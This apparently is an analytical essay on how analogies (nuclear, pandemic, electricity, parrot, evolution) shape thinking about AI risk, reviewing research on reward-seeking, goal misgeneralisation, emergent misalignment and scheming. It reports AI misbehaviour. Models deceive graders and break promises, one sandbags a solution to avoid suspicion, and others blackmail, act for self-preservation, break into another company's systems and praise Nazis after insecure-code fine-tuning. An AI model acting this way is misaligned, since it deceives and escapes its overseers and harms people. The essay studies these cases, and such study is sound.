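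So chip monitoring could serve one purpose of uranium monitoring, revealing a big project while it is under way, but it could not contain a model that somebody has already trained and copied. Inspections also require an agreement to inspect. According to one work Hatz reviews, the treaty that limits the spread of nuclear weapons became possible only when both superpowers were vulnerable and stood to gain from it. The major powers have no such shared understanding about AI.

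### Is a pandemic a better comparison?

Researchers have often compared the risks of AI with those of pandemics and biological weapons. A virus, like a copied model but unlike a bomb, can spread from a single release. David Manheim objects to this comparison in *Biorisk is an Unhelpful Analogy for AI Risk*. He is not against comparisons in general, and Hatz's review includes work of his that draws on nuclear safety.

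Manheim's best argument is that pathogens and AI systems threaten different kinds of target. A pathogen attacks bodies, which change slowly, have evolved defences and are intensively researched. An AI system could do damage through computers, markets, courts or elections, most of which weren't designed to withstand a clever attacker. A commenter pointed out that pathogens can also attack crops and ecosystems, and Manheim replied that those hosts are fairly static and well adapted too. The difference matters to anyone hoping for an AI equivalent of a vaccine, because a vaccine prepares one well-studied kind of target.

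Manheim also argues that biology has a treaty banning biological weapons, safety standards for laboratories and established bodies that collect reports of disease, while AI had almost nothing similar when he wrote. This objection to the analogy is less convincing, because if biology has working institutions and AI does not, that is a reason to study how biology's institutions work. Some of the gaps have also narrowed. For instance, the EU's AI Act now requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents.

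Another commenter thought the question was badly posed. He argued that asking whether the similarities between AI and biology outweigh the differences is like asking whether he and Manheim are more alike than different. They are very alike in anatomy but perhaps not at all in their taste in films. Manheim agreed that careful people can make such distinctions. He is happy to say that COVID-19 shows the value of acting early against something that grows exponentially. But he opposes the general claim that governments should regulate AI as they regulate pathogens, because he thinks audiences hear it without the qualifications.

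The commenter is right about the logic, and philosophers say the same about analogies. Manheim worries about what audiences do with them, and logic can't settle that question.

### Electricity and the slow factory

Comparing AI with nuclear weapons or pandemics suggests that governments may have to act quickly. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, prefer to compare AI with electricity and other general-purpose technologies. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they predict that AI will take decades to transform the economy, even if the technology improves quickly.

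Narayanan and Kapoor base their argument on the electrification of factories. A steam-powered factory typically had one large engine that turned a long shaft, and belts from the shaft drove all the machines. When electricity arrived, many owners just replaced the engine with a big electric motor and gained little. The large gains came decades later, after owners gave each machine its own motor, rearranged the machines to suit the work and retrained their staff. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread at a similar pace because organisations, laws and habits will again have to change. They expect it to spread most slowly where mistakes are dangerous.

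Unlike electricity, which needed a new network of wires, AI reaches its users over the existing internet, and companies let people try it for free. These differences explain why so many people have tried chatbots, but they don't affect the main argument, which is about reorganising work. A more serious difference is that an electric motor could not help anyone redesign the factory, whereas an AI system can draft the new procedures, write the software and train the staff, and may get better at this every year.

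Anthropic's 2026 figures, described earlier, partly support both sides. Within six months, Claude came to lead about a quarter of the company's research and development, which is very fast compared with the adoption of electric motors. But people still had to check the code, and the pace of research rose much less, as in a factory that installed a new motor but kept the old shaft.

Anthropic is an extreme case, however. It makes the technology, its staff are experts in using it, and nearly all of their work happens on computers. Its experience suggests that adoption can take months when there are no obstacles, but it is a poor guide to how quickly a hospital or a court would adopt AI. If ordinary firms became much more productive within two or three years of adopting AI agents, that would be strong evidence against the forecast of slow diffusion. Widespread use alone would not refute it,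 since factories had electric motors long before the motors made them much more productive.

The forecast is also about the whole economy. Even if it is right, one company with an unusually capable model could cause a disaster long before most firms have reorganised. A government could therefore learn from the history of electricity how quickly jobs might change, and still need something like nuclear inspections for the most dangerous projects.

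### Fifty-five comparisons, and some judges

Maas's survey for LawAI lists 55 analogies for AI. He groups them by whether they describe what AI is (a brain, an alien), how it works (an evolutionary process, a parrot), how people relate to it (a tool, a slave), what it is used for (an adviser, a weapon) or its side effects (a pollutant, a source of unexpected disasters). He says that a metaphor cannot really be wrong, only more or less suitable for some purpose. This seems right when an analogy is used to picture or explain AI, but an analogy offered as evidence can be wrong, because the prediction it supports can fail.

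The choice of analogy can affect policy well before anyone tests a prediction. Regulators who think of AI as a product will tend to use product-safety law, which may miss risks that arise while a company is developing a model. Maas also describes how Soviet philosophers in the 1950s rejected the analogy between people and machines. Soviet scientists came to treat computers only as tools for human thinkers, and the Soviet Academy of Sciences did not recognise the label "AI" until 1987.

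Analogies have a more formal role in court, where judges often have to decide which older case a new technology resembles. In *Olmstead v. United States* (1928), the US Supreme Court considered whether federal agents needed a warrant to tap a suspect's telephone. Chief Justice Taft wrote for the majority that the wires outside a house were no more part of it than the highways they ran along, so the agents had not searched anything. Justice Brandeis dissented, arguing that a private telephone call was essentially the same as a sealed letter in the post, which the Constitution already protected. The government won by five votes to four, but it would probably have lost if the Court had accepted the comparison with a letter. The Court did not abandon Taft's view until 1967.

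Artists who sued the makers of image generators called the systems sophisticated collage tools that store compressed copies of their pictures. Defenders answered that the models don't store such copies and are more like an art inspector who takes every possible measurement of a picture. The artists' description makes the companies look like copyists, while copyright law may not cover what the defenders describe.

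In June 2025, two American judges disagreed about whether training AI models on books is like teaching children to write. William Alsup ruled that Anthropic's use of books to train its models was fair use, which needs no permission, though he did not extend this to the pirated copies the company had kept in a library. The authors suing Anthropic had complained that its models would produce competing works, and Alsup compared this to complaining about schools that teach children to write well. Two days later, in a case against Meta, Vince Chhabria rejected the comparison because a child cannot produce a practically endless supply of competing books. He thought this kind of harm would often make such training unlawful, but he ruled for Meta because the authors had offered too little evidence of it. The companies won on training both times, but the comparison changed the legal test and what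 future authors will need to prove.

These judges were mainly deciding which cases the law ought to treat alike, rather than forecasting. That decision depends on the law's purpose as well as on the facts about the machine.

### Do comparisons change minds?

Judges have to give reasons for choosing a comparison, but most people who hear one do not examine it. The best-known evidence that this matters is the experiment mentioned earlier from *Metaphors We Think With* (Thibodeau and Boroditsky, 2011). In it, 485 students read a short report on rising crime in an invented city, with the same statistics for everyone. Half read that crime was a wild beast preying on the city, and the rest that it was a virus infecting the city. When asked what the city should do, 74 percent of the beast group and 56 percent of the virus group favoured policing and punishment over social reform. Only 3 percent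 of the students named the metaphor as an influence on their answer.

In a second experiment, the two reports differed by a single word, and the gap was almost as large. The effect disappeared when people only supplied a synonym for "beast" or "virus" before reading a report that contained neither word, so the metaphor itself seemed to cause the effect. *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning* (Thibodeau and Boroditsky, 2013) found an effect even when people chose from a list of policies.

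Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014), in *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?*, ran four experiments and found no such effect. They added a group that read that crime was simply a "problem", and in two of the experiments they also asked for people's views beforehand. They scored each person's top two policies from 0 (both reform) to 2 (both enforcement). In the largest experiment, with 1,026 people, the average was 1.05 for those who read that crime was a beast, 1.09 for a virus and 1.10 for a problem. Reading about crime at all did move people toward enforcement. In the American experiment that measured views before and after, the average rose from 0.75 to 1.15, whatever the wording.

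In *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape*, Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2015) replied that people had come to see one of the policies differently. In 2011 people rated neighbourhood watch programmes at 59 on a 100-point scale, leaning slightly towards enforcement. By 2014 the rating had fallen to 37, closer to reform. When Thibodeau and Boroditsky reclassified this option and combined some of the earlier data with a new experiment, the effect reappeared in the predicted direction but was much smaller.

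| Experiment | Favoured enforcement: beast | Favoured enforcement: virus | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011, several metaphorical words | 74% | 56% | 18 |
| 2011, one word | 71% | 54% | 17 |
| 2015, combined data, option reclassified | 34.0% | 29.6% | 4.4 |
| 2015, choice of two policies | 61.0% | 53.4% | 7.6 |

The reclassification is reasonable, but they made it after a failed replication, and the result depends heavily on it. Under the old classification, the same combined data showed an effect in the opposite direction. The last experiment in the table is a better test because it left out the disputed option. Its reported p-value of 0.039 comes from testing whether more than half of all choices matched the metaphor. Comparing the beast and virus groups directly gives a p-value of about 0.08, which most researchers would not count as significant.

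The metaphor's effect fell from about 0.18 in the first experiment to 0.09 in the last, as measured by Cohen's w, where 0.1 is small and 0.3 is medium. Thibodeau and Boroditsky wrote in 2011 that the metaphor made more difference than being a Democrat or a Republican, but in the last experiment the parties differed by about 22 points and the metaphors by fewer than 8. A German-language replication from 2016 offers some support for the effect, and FORRT's replication database lists it as successful in its entry on *Metaphors We Think With*. Most likely, a metaphor can shift some people's views a little, and the early results exaggerated how much.

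Crime is also a familiar subject, and people may be easier to sway about something as new as AI, or harder to sway if they have already heard many competing comparisons. An experiment could give people the same facts about AI but describe it to different groups as a child, a chimpanzee or just a computer program, then ask which policies they favour and how likely they think a catastrophe is. Researchers would need about 1,600 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a 5-percentage-point gap between two groups on an evenly divided question.

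Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to break down what guests on the Lex Fridman podcast said about AI risk. On existential risk, optimists and pessimists disagreed mostly about causes and forecasts, such as how fast abilities will grow and whether people could recover from a failure, and seldom about current facts. One guest, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, compared permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine. The comparison was one premise among many in his argument, which also relied on claims about software bugs and self-modifying systems.

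This suggests that swapping one metaphor for another would not settle many disputes among experts, although Koçak and colleagues did not test that. They analysed what people said, and the guests may have first formed their causal beliefs from a vivid comparison. About a third of the causal premises were implicit, so the language models had to infer them. An analogy can easily introduce an unstated assumption into an argument without anyone defending it.

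The crime experiments show unusually clearly that a metaphor can persuade without being evidence. Participants were randomly assigned to read "beast" or "virus", so the word carried no information about Addison. Its likelihood ratio was exactly 1, and anyone whose opinion it changed was persuaded by something that was not evidence. The history of factory electrification is nearly the reverse, because it is real evidence about how slowly organisations change but has alarmed hardly anyone.

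## Have comparisons misled people about how neural networks learn and behave?

Some comparisons are harder to notice than those to a beast or a virus because they have become technical terms. Engineers say that a model "learns", gets a "reward" and "tries" to solve a problem. Freire and colleagues point out that even an ordinary verb can suggest a mind. Someone who reads "ChatGPT says that Paris is the capital of France" may take ChatGPT for a speaker with beliefs about France. The researchers call this "linguistic pareidolia", after the tendency to see faces in clouds, and warn that experts slip into similar language. Other comparisons, such as the parrot, encourage people to assume that there is no understanding behind the words. Both kinds of comparison create expectations about what models will do, and experiments can now test some of these expectations.

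### Does a model want its reward?

In ordinary speech, a reward is something pleasant that people work for. Textbooks describe reinforcement learning as learning to maximise reward, so it is natural to picture a trained model as a creature that craves reward. This picture supports the alarming prediction that a clever enough model will seize whatever controls its reward and set it to the maximum.

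Alex Turner, an AI researcher who wrote his doctorate on reinforcement learning, argued in 2022 that this prediction owes too much to the word. In a simple form of reinforcement learning, the computer changes the parameters after each answer like this:

θ ← θ + η r ∇ log π(y)

Here π(y) is the probability that the model gives answer y, r is the reward for that answer, and, as before, θ is the set of parameters and η is the step size. The reward only determines how far the parameters move towards making the answer more likely. Suppose a model gives some answer half the time, a single parameter sets the log odds of that answer, and η is 1. A reward of 1 then raises the answer's probability to 62 percent, and a reward of 2 to 73 percent. The network does not need to receive r as an input, and it may contain nothing that represents reward.

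Turner suggested replacing "reward" with "cognition-updater" to see whether the prediction still sounds natural. He imagined a trainer who presses a button whenever an AI puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens whatever led to that action, such as recognising rubbish and reaching for it. The AI may later work out what the button does, but Turner saw no reason for it to seize the button, because the presses had never strengthened any thoughts about buttons. Training also cannot favour a desire for reward over a desire for tidy floors if the two always earn the same score, as with the red doors. Some theorems guarantee that a learner will eventually learn the highest-reward behaviour, but they assume that it keeps trying every possible action, and a robot that did so in the real world would soon destroy itself.

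According to the forum question *When is reward ever the optimization target*, the writer Gwern disagreed with Turner and thought that reward is the target for a broad range of methods. They may partly disagree about what "target" means. Training searches for parameters that earn more reward, but the resulting network may or may not pursue reward.

Turner, who had warned people about a misleading word, was himself misled by a comparison with human development, and he has since withdrawn the argument it supported. He had reasoned that a system would have to develop a desire for reward early in training, before it knew what reward was. People seemed to fit this, since they come to love their friends long before they hear about reward circuits in the brain. But a language model starts reinforcement learning after pretraining on plenty of text about reinforcement learning, so it may already have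 thoughts about reward that training can strengthen.

He still predicts that ordinary training alone will not produce a system that prefers reward to doing its task. He distinguishes this from the cheating developers often see, in which a model finds an unintended way to pass a test. In one Anthropic experiment, researchers led a model step by step towards rewriting its own reward function, and it did so in a tiny fraction of about 33,000 trials.

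### What models do for their graders

A grader is the automated process that scores a model's outputs. If the grader always rewards what the developers want, a model that follows the grader behaves the same as one that follows the developers. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to tell the two apart. The researchers were from OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception.

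Researchers wrote two sets of fictional memos, articles and papers, thousands in all, and fine-tuned a separate copy of a model on each set. In one set, the grader preferred double quotation marks in code and users preferred single ones. The other set reversed these preferences. The researchers then gave both copies ordinary programming tasks to see whose preference each followed. They used fine-tuning instead of just stating the preferences in the prompt because a capable model might recognise a test. The documents never described how AI models behave, so the copies had no behaviour to imitate.

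The researchers first tried the method on three models they had trained themselves, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The method usually identified the right target, but the model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader on three of the four sets of tasks.

They then tested four snapshots of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, from a training run that aimed to improve ability and included no safety training. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, later snapshots sided with the grader more often. The results changed much less when the conflict was between users and OpenAI's leadership, so reinforcement learning had not just made the model more responsive to authority in general.

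A further test involved honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, then choose between keeping that promise and completing a coding task. In one set of documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. In the other, the grader rewarded honesty while the leadership wanted the task finished. The table gives the share of trials in which the model broke its promise.

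| Snapshot of o3 | Documents in which the grader rewards finishing | Documents in which the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

Switching the documents multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 2 for the early snapshot and about 68 for the late one. The late snapshot already broke its promise about 87 percent of the time before fine-tuning, so most of the change came from the documents that favoured honesty. In one transcript, which the researchers picked for its clarity, the model wrote that the leadership wanted honesty and that the grader would run the tests, and it called its plan "explicit deception" before carrying it out.

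This weakens the reassurance that people might take from Turner's argument, because a model that never tampers with its reward can still learn to do what scores well when its developers want something else. It doesn't refute his prediction, though. Højmark and colleagues count a model as reward-seeking even if it satisfies the grader only as a means to something else, and their tasks did not offer a choice between tampering with the reward and doing the job.

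The evidence on the trend comes from one training run and mostly from short programming tasks. The researchers also had to adjust the documents many times to get reliable results, so if another model showed no reward-seeking, that might only mean the documents had failed.

### What the parrot left out

Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and their co-authors coined the phrase "stochastic parrot" for a system that stitches together pieces of text "without any reference to meaning". In *Metaphors for AI, and why I don’t like them*, Boaz Barak accepts that this is literally true in one sense, because pretraining scores a model only on how well it predicts text. But he thinks this score is a poor guide to what a model can do, and illustrates this with two sizes of GPT-3, a language model from 2020.

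The loss in pretraining is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the word that actually came next, so a loss of L corresponds to a typical probability of e⁻ᴸ. The smaller model had a loss of 1.97, which corresponds to a probability of about 14 percent, and the larger one had a loss of 1.73, which corresponds to about 17.7 percent. The larger model was only slightly better at the imitation that the parrot comparison describes, yet its accuracy at subtracting three-digit numbers was 94.2 percent, compared with 9.2 percent for the smaller model.

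Some of this jump may come from the scoring, since one wrong digit makes the whole answer wrong. If every answer had three digits and errors in the digits were independent, accuracy on each digit would have risen from about 45 to 98 percent. That is still a large improvement, and nobody could have predicted it from the small change in loss or from the comparison to a parrot.

A defender could fairly reply that the phrase was about meaning, and that correct subtraction doesn't prove a model understands numbers. Barak also notes that many of the original paper's criticisms of large models don't depend on the metaphor. But if the metaphor is compatible with any level of ability, it can't support the common conclusion that language models will never do anything impressive.

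The parrot comparison also fits later training less well than pretraining, because reinforcement learning doesn't score a model on how closely its output resembles existing text. Barak gives the example of AlphaGo, which began by predicting human moves at Go and then surpassed human players by playing against itself. The comparison also wouldn't lead anyone to expect a model to look for the program that will grade its work, as o3 snapshots did in up to a third of samples on some of the tests by Højmark and colleagues.

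Barak prefers to compare deep learning with human learning, but he is careful about what he infers from the comparison. Children learn to count before they learn algebra, which suggests that networks should benefit greatly from seeing easy material before hard material. As of 2023, he had not seen a convincing demonstration that they do.

Barak was too optimistic about the problem illustrated by the fable of the genie, who grants wishes literally and in the least helpful way. He described it as the familiar problem of optimising an imperfect measure too hard, which engineers can often reduce by stopping training early or adjusting a single setting. Three years later, the problem was still common. Højmark and colleagues report that when METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the model hid exploits in its interim submissions to reveal what a task's secret tests contained. Its detected cheating rate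 was the highest METR had recorded for a public model under the same basic set-up. The problem may still be solvable, but the old remedies have not been enough.

### Coins and X-rays

In the genie story, the person asks for the wrong thing, but goal misgeneralisation can happen even when the reward is right. A system learns a goal that matches the intended one throughout training, then competently pursues it in a new situation where the two differ. In the standard early example, the CoinRun agent still ran to the end of the level after researchers moved the coin. Højmark and colleagues recount a similar case from 2018, in which a program meant to detect pneumonia had learned to recognise which hospital took the X-ray. Recognising the hospital can improve a program's score when some hospitals see more pneumonia than others, but it is useless for diagnosing a patient.

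Someone reasoning from human evolution would have expected failures of this kind, as would a breeder who remembered the bullying hens, but the training levels alone are enough to predict them. The coin was always at the end of the level, just as every door in the maze was red. The remedy is also the same, which is to vary the training levels.

Højmark and colleagues explain why this remedy may fail for a model that pursues its grader's approval. A developer can separate a coin from a wall, but separating approval from a high score is much harder because the grader decides the score. A model that correctly guesses what the grader wants will also do well on any new training tasks the developer adds.

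The hens are a poor comparison here because a hen doesn't know that somebody is counting her eggs. Children are a better one, since many behave well only while an adult is watching. Unlike parents, who have to rely on what a child says and does, developers can also look inside the system. In Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor of the network's internal activity found signs of grader awareness in about 5 percent of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading.

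### When a bad habit spreads

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models to answer requests for programming help with insecure code, without warning the user. The models then misbehaved in conversations unrelated to code, praising Nazis, lying about facts and giving dangerous medical advice. The researchers called this emergent misalignment. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 20 percent of GPT-4o's answers were misaligned, and that the share rose to 65 percent when the questions had a format that recalled the training.

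The original experiment had two controls. Models trained to write secure code did not become misaligned. Models trained on the same insecure code, but with a user who had asked for it for a legitimate purpose such as teaching a class, did not become misaligned on ordinary questions either. The code alone was therefore not enough to explain the change. Betley and his colleagues suggested that the change depended on whether the training examples implied that the code's writer had bad intentions.

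A study Anthropic published in late 2025 linked this effect to reward hacking. Monte MacDiarmid and his colleagues found that models that learned to cheat in a realistic reinforcement-learning set-up also became misaligned in other ways. Further training on chat-like prompts removed the misalignment in tests that resembled a chat, but up to 70 percent of it remained in some tests where the model acted on its own over many steps.

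Telling the model during training that the cheating was allowed worked better, reducing the broader misalignment by 75 to 90 percent. This technique, called inoculation prompting, is meant to stop cheating from leading to other bad behaviour, but it doesn't make cheating less rewarding. MacDiarmid and his colleagues proposed that models learn during pretraining to associate cheating with other bad behaviour, and that permission interrupts this association. Anthropic has started using the technique to train Claude.

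Dubiński and colleagues then tested several such remedies. They asked the fine-tuned models ordinary questions, such as how to make a quick buck, and then similar questions with a cue from the training data. The cue might be a mention of the sea, a request to answer in a line of Python code, or a note that the answer was for a class.

| Training data | Model | Misaligned answers to ordinary questions | With a cue |
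|---|---|---|---|
| 20% poisonous fish recipes, 80% harmless recipes | GPT-4o | 0% | 1.4% to 8.7% on three questions |
| 90% insecure code, 10% harmless conversations | GPT-4o | under 0.4% | 25.0% |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 harmless conversations | GPT-4o | near 0% | 0.41% |
| Insecure code that users requested for a legitimate purpose | GPT-4.1 | near 0% | 7.1% |

The rates vary widely. Later training on harmless conversations nearly solved the problem, while diluting the bad data mostly hid it. The fourth result is also fragile, because GPT-4o showed almost no effect after the same training. But a developer who asked only ordinary questions would have approved all four models.

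The researchers trained GPT-4.1 on a small number of answers that matched Hitler's biography, written in a distinctive format. The resulting models called themselves Hitler in 31 percent of answers when the question used that format. The researchers then tried inoculation prompting, repeating the training with an instruction to adopt an unexpected character when roleplaying. This almost eliminated the problem in nine of ten models when the instruction was later removed, but those nine called themselves Hitler nearly every time it was present. Some of them also did so when instructed never to adopt unexpected characters.

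Unlike these experiments, Anthropic's method trains a model on its own answers and includes the model's written reasoning. Both differences probably help. In a separate experiment, Dubiński and colleagues taught GPT-4.1 to give obviously wrong answers to trivia questions, with an instruction that permitted this. When they later repeated the instruction, 21.6 percent of answers to unrelated questions were misaligned if the training answers came from another model, compared with 11.6 percent if they came from GPT-4.1 itself. For another model, DeepSeek-V3.1, including written reasoning helped reduce the rate from 18.4 to 3.1 percent. The researchers did not test full reinforcement learning, so these figures can't show how much hidden misalignment remains in Claude.

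### Which comparisons would have predicted this?

People can easily make an analogy fit a result they already know. A fairer test is to ask what someone would have expected from the analogy if they had known only how the researchers planned to train the model.

Comparing training to evolution would have helped people predict how the CoinRun agent behaved, but not what happened when models were trained on insecure code. Natural selection can make an animal like something that usually goes along with survival. The comparison doesn't suggest that a model trained to write insecure code will start to praise Nazis, or that a legitimate reason for requesting the code would prevent this.

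The comparison with breeding would have led people to expect some side effects, because selecting for one trait often changes others. Breeding pugs for flat faces, for example, also gave them breathing problems. But a breeder's reason for wanting a flat face doesn't change how it affects the dog's breathing, whereas the effects of training on the same insecure code depended on the reason given in the request.

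Comparing training to childhood works better. Parents worry that a child who gets away with cheating in class will become dishonest elsewhere, but they also know that a child can bluff at cards without becoming a liar, because everyone has agreed that bluffing is part of the game. This comparison might have led someone to think of inoculation prompting. It probably would not have helped them predict that a model trained on sloppy code would praise Hitler, and it gave no reason to expect that a request for Python formatting could bring the bad behaviour back.

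The best match may be with writing fiction, which is not one of the usual comparisons. A writer continuing a story about a programmer who secretly sabotages customers will probably make him unpleasant in other ways too. Pretraining teaches a model which traits tend to go together in human writing, so fine-tuning on sabotage could strengthen a whole character. The parrot metaphor is also accurate here, since the character comes from the text. Dubiński and colleagues describe their models as having different "personas" for different cues. But a novelist does not normally change a character when the file format changes, and developers could not have used any of these comparisons to predict which cues to test.

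### Is the misbehaviour alien or human?

Yudkowsky and Soares believe that training gives AI systems motives quite unlike ours. Barnett and colleagues quote six lines of evidence from the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which Yudkowsky and Soares present as signs that AI systems steer in "alien directions that only mostly coincide with helpfulness":

- Claude Opus 4 blackmailed people, schemed, wrote self-spreading programs and left messages for itself.
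- Several models chose to let a person die to preserve themselves, in a fictional scenario that Anthropic had constructed.
- Claude 3.7 Sonnet regularly cheated on programming tasks.
- Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, made antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler".
- ChatGPT became extremely flattering after an update.
- Chatbots drove some users to delusion, psychosis and suicide.

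Barnett and colleagues answer that every item on this list is recognisably human. Hitler was a real person, and people also flatter, cheat and blackmail. They conclude that the evidence fits a theory of human drives better than one of alien drives. They add that such behaviour is rare and that, if we would accept superintelligent humans, we should presumably accept AI systems that are morally similar to humans.

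Human-looking misbehaviour by an AI model is weak evidence that its motives are human. A model trained on human writing would probably misbehave in these ways whether its motives were human or alien, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1. Yudkowsky and Soares dismiss a chatbot's friendly words because training made it produce them. By the same reasoning, they can't treat Grok's antisemitic words as a clear view of its motives, since human writing contains plenty of examples of those too.

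It may help to distinguish a model's behaviour from what triggers it. Almost everything that emergently misaligned models say has a human precedent, but a person who is kind in conversation doesn't usually become cruel when asked to answer in a line of code. Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar point about jailbreaks, prompts designed to defeat a model's safety training, some of which provoke very odd behaviour. Barnett and colleagues reply that nobody should expect a superintelligence to operate in a world where its inputs are chosen to confuse it. That reply is reasonable for jailbreaks but works less well for the experiments by Dubiński and colleagues, where some triggers were innocent requests that a user might make by chance.

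Reward-seeking is harder to classify. Students are known to learn the examiner's preferences instead of the subject. Anthropic has described how Claude Mythos Preview obtained the correct answers without permission, then handed in a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". Many people would understand this reasoning immediately, which makes the behavior easier to anticipate but doesn't make it safe. Humans include tyrants and swindlers as well as kind colleagues, so calling an AI "morally similar to humans" is reassuring only if we know which humans it resembles.

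Researchers could test the two sides' claims better with predictions than with labels. They could describe a model's training to people who know human behaviour well and ask them to predict where the model will misbehave. If the predictions were good, a comparison with human drives would be useful whatever causes the behaviour. If people could predict the kinds of misconduct but not the situations that trigger it, both sides would be partly right. The experiments so far seem to suggest this mixed result.

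### Can developers fix faults as they find them?

In their comparison with Microsoft, Barnett and colleagues argue that developers can correct AI systems step by step, an approach that depends less on the systems' motives. They point out that cars, planes and electrical goods became safer this way, and they expect the most plausible future risks to be ones that have precedents, such as flattery and reward hacking.

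Inoculation prompting supports this view. Researchers learned that a known fault could spread, found a simple remedy and began using it before the problem caused a disaster. OpenAI also acted early, according to a September 2026 report in The Wall Street Journal. It shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model failed to stay reliably within its authorised scope in internal tests. Barnett and colleagues recommend this approach of testing a model and holding it back if the results are poor.

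In August 2026, METR reported that the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the scorer for their test worked. Reward hacking had been a known problem for a decade, and its effects had grown from an agent going round in circles in a video game to an attack on another company. The incident shows that a familiar fault can do more harm as models become more capable, even while developers work on it. It doesn't show that iteration has failed, because OpenAI could still respond.

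Iteration also requires developers to notice faults, which hidden misalignment makes harder. Suppose that one conversation in 10,000 contains a cue and that the model misbehaves in a quarter of those. A developer who tests 1,000 random conversations has only about a 2.5 percent chance of seeing any misbehaviour. If users hold 10 million conversations, the model will misbehave in about 250. The developer would probably hear about some of them and could retrain the model. Fixing faults after release is good enough when a bad conversation does limited harm, but not when one failure could be catastrophic.

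The usual answer is to test more widely, including in situations that resemble the training data, which should catch more faults like those in the table. It may not help much with a model that recognises tests, because such a model could behave well in all of them. Højmark and colleagues also cite earlier work in which training against deception generalised less well when the model was more aware of its graders. If that pattern holds, developers could correct a fault in the situations they check but leave it in place elsewhere.

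How serious this is depends partly on whether today's models are a good guide to later ones. Developers can measure some of the problem in current models. If reward-seeking fell from one generation to the next, including in tests the models did not recognise as tests, Barnett and colleagues would have much better evidence than a falling number of complaints. Reward-seeking rose in the o3 run, but nobody had tried to prevent it there.

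## Are arguments that avoid analogy more reliable?

In January 2024 Barnett urged people who argue about AI risk to stop relying on analogies and give detailed arguments about AI systems themselves. He objected that comparing AI to aliens or chimpanzees makes speakers sound as if they have a worked-out model of AI when they may have none. He still accepted analogies as explanations. An argument based on measuring whether reward-seeking falls from one generation of models to the next would meet his standard, because the evidence comes from AI models rather than from apes or companies.

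Barnett also described the future he expected, which he called a "straightforward extrapolation" of current trends. Companies would shape AI systems to do jobs that people do now, and the systems would share human concepts, live among us in large numbers and befriend hundreds of millions of people. One commenter said the passage reassures readers by making them think of children, and that the same facts would worry someone who had just read about opaque minds that learned from the internet, including everything there about manipulating people. Barnett answered that he had meant the passage as a picture, not an argument, and added a note to his post saying so.

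Another commenter asked what makes an extrapolation straightforward. This is harder to answer, because anyone who extrapolates has to choose which trend to extend. Chatbots have become better at following instructions and also at working for hours without any, and extending the first trend suggests a more comforting future than extending the second. Either way, the argument assumes that systems more capable than people will continue a pattern set by less capable ones. It is therefore an analogy, even if nobody calls it one, with today's models as the source and later models as the target.

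Barnett thought today's models must at least be a better source of analogies than aliens, since nobody has met an alien. A third commenter replied that a familiar source can do more harm, because people may think they understand ChatGPT, whereas they know they are guessing about aliens. Barnett doubted that comparing AI to aliens makes anyone humble, since the word "aliens" reminds people of films about invaders. These are guesses about how listeners react, and an experiment like the one on crime metaphors could test them.

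Other arguments start from a count, a proof or a measurement and don't seem to compare AI with anything. They still need a premise that connects that result to the AI systems in question, and that premise is usually where they go wrong.

### How many rules fit the same data?

A counting argument is an argument that an outcome is likely because it occurs in most of the possibilities consistent with the evidence. An example small enough to check by hand shows which assumptions such an argument depends on.

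Imagine a program that decides whether to hand over a file. It receives four yes-or-no facts: whether someone asked for the file, whether that person has permission, whether it is a weekday and whether the file is large. These facts can combine in 16 ways. A rule gives a yes-or-no answer for each combination, so there are 2¹⁶, or 65,536, possible rules. Suppose the training examples cover 12 of the 16 combinations and leave out the four in which someone asks without permission. In every example, the right answer is yes if someone asked and no if nobody did. The examples don't determine the answers in the four missing cases, so 2⁴, or 16, rules fit all the examples.

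Suppose the developers want the program to hand over the file whenever someone asks. If all 16 rules are equally likely, the program has a 1 in 16 chance of learning the rule they want.

But nothing in the data makes the rules equally likely. The other 15 rules are the same as the intended one except that they make exceptions in some of the missing cases, such as refusing a large file on a weekday to someone without permission. Naming one combination out of 16 takes four bits. Now suppose that training picks at random among programs of a fixed length, instead of among rules, and that any bits a program doesn't need can be either 0 or 1. Each exception uses up four bits that would otherwise be free, so a rule with one exception has 1/16 as many programs as the rule with none, and a rule with two has 1/256 as many. Adding up the programs for all 16 rules, the intended rule's share is

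1 / (1 + 1/16)⁴ ≈ 0.78

The chance of success rises from 6 percent to 78 percent, although the examples and the 16 rules are the same. Counting rules and counting programs are both legitimate, but they rest on different assumptions about which rules training is likely to produce.

A preference for simple rules can also favour the wrong rule. If the developers wanted the program to give files only to people who ask and have permission, that rule would fit all 12 examples too. But it is longer, because it mentions two facts instead of one, so training would probably produce a program that gives files to anyone who asks. Adding a few examples in which people without permission ask for files and are refused would fix this.

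### Are there more schemers than honest models?

Some people use a counting argument to predict scheming, in which a model behaves well during training as a way to gain power later. Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs* (2023) examines this argument, which starts from the premise that a model that sincerely pursues what training rewards must have a fairly specific goal. A schemer could have almost any long-term goal, because good scores now and power later would help with nearly all of them. The argument concludes that many more possible schemers than non-schemers would score well, so training will probably produce a schemer.

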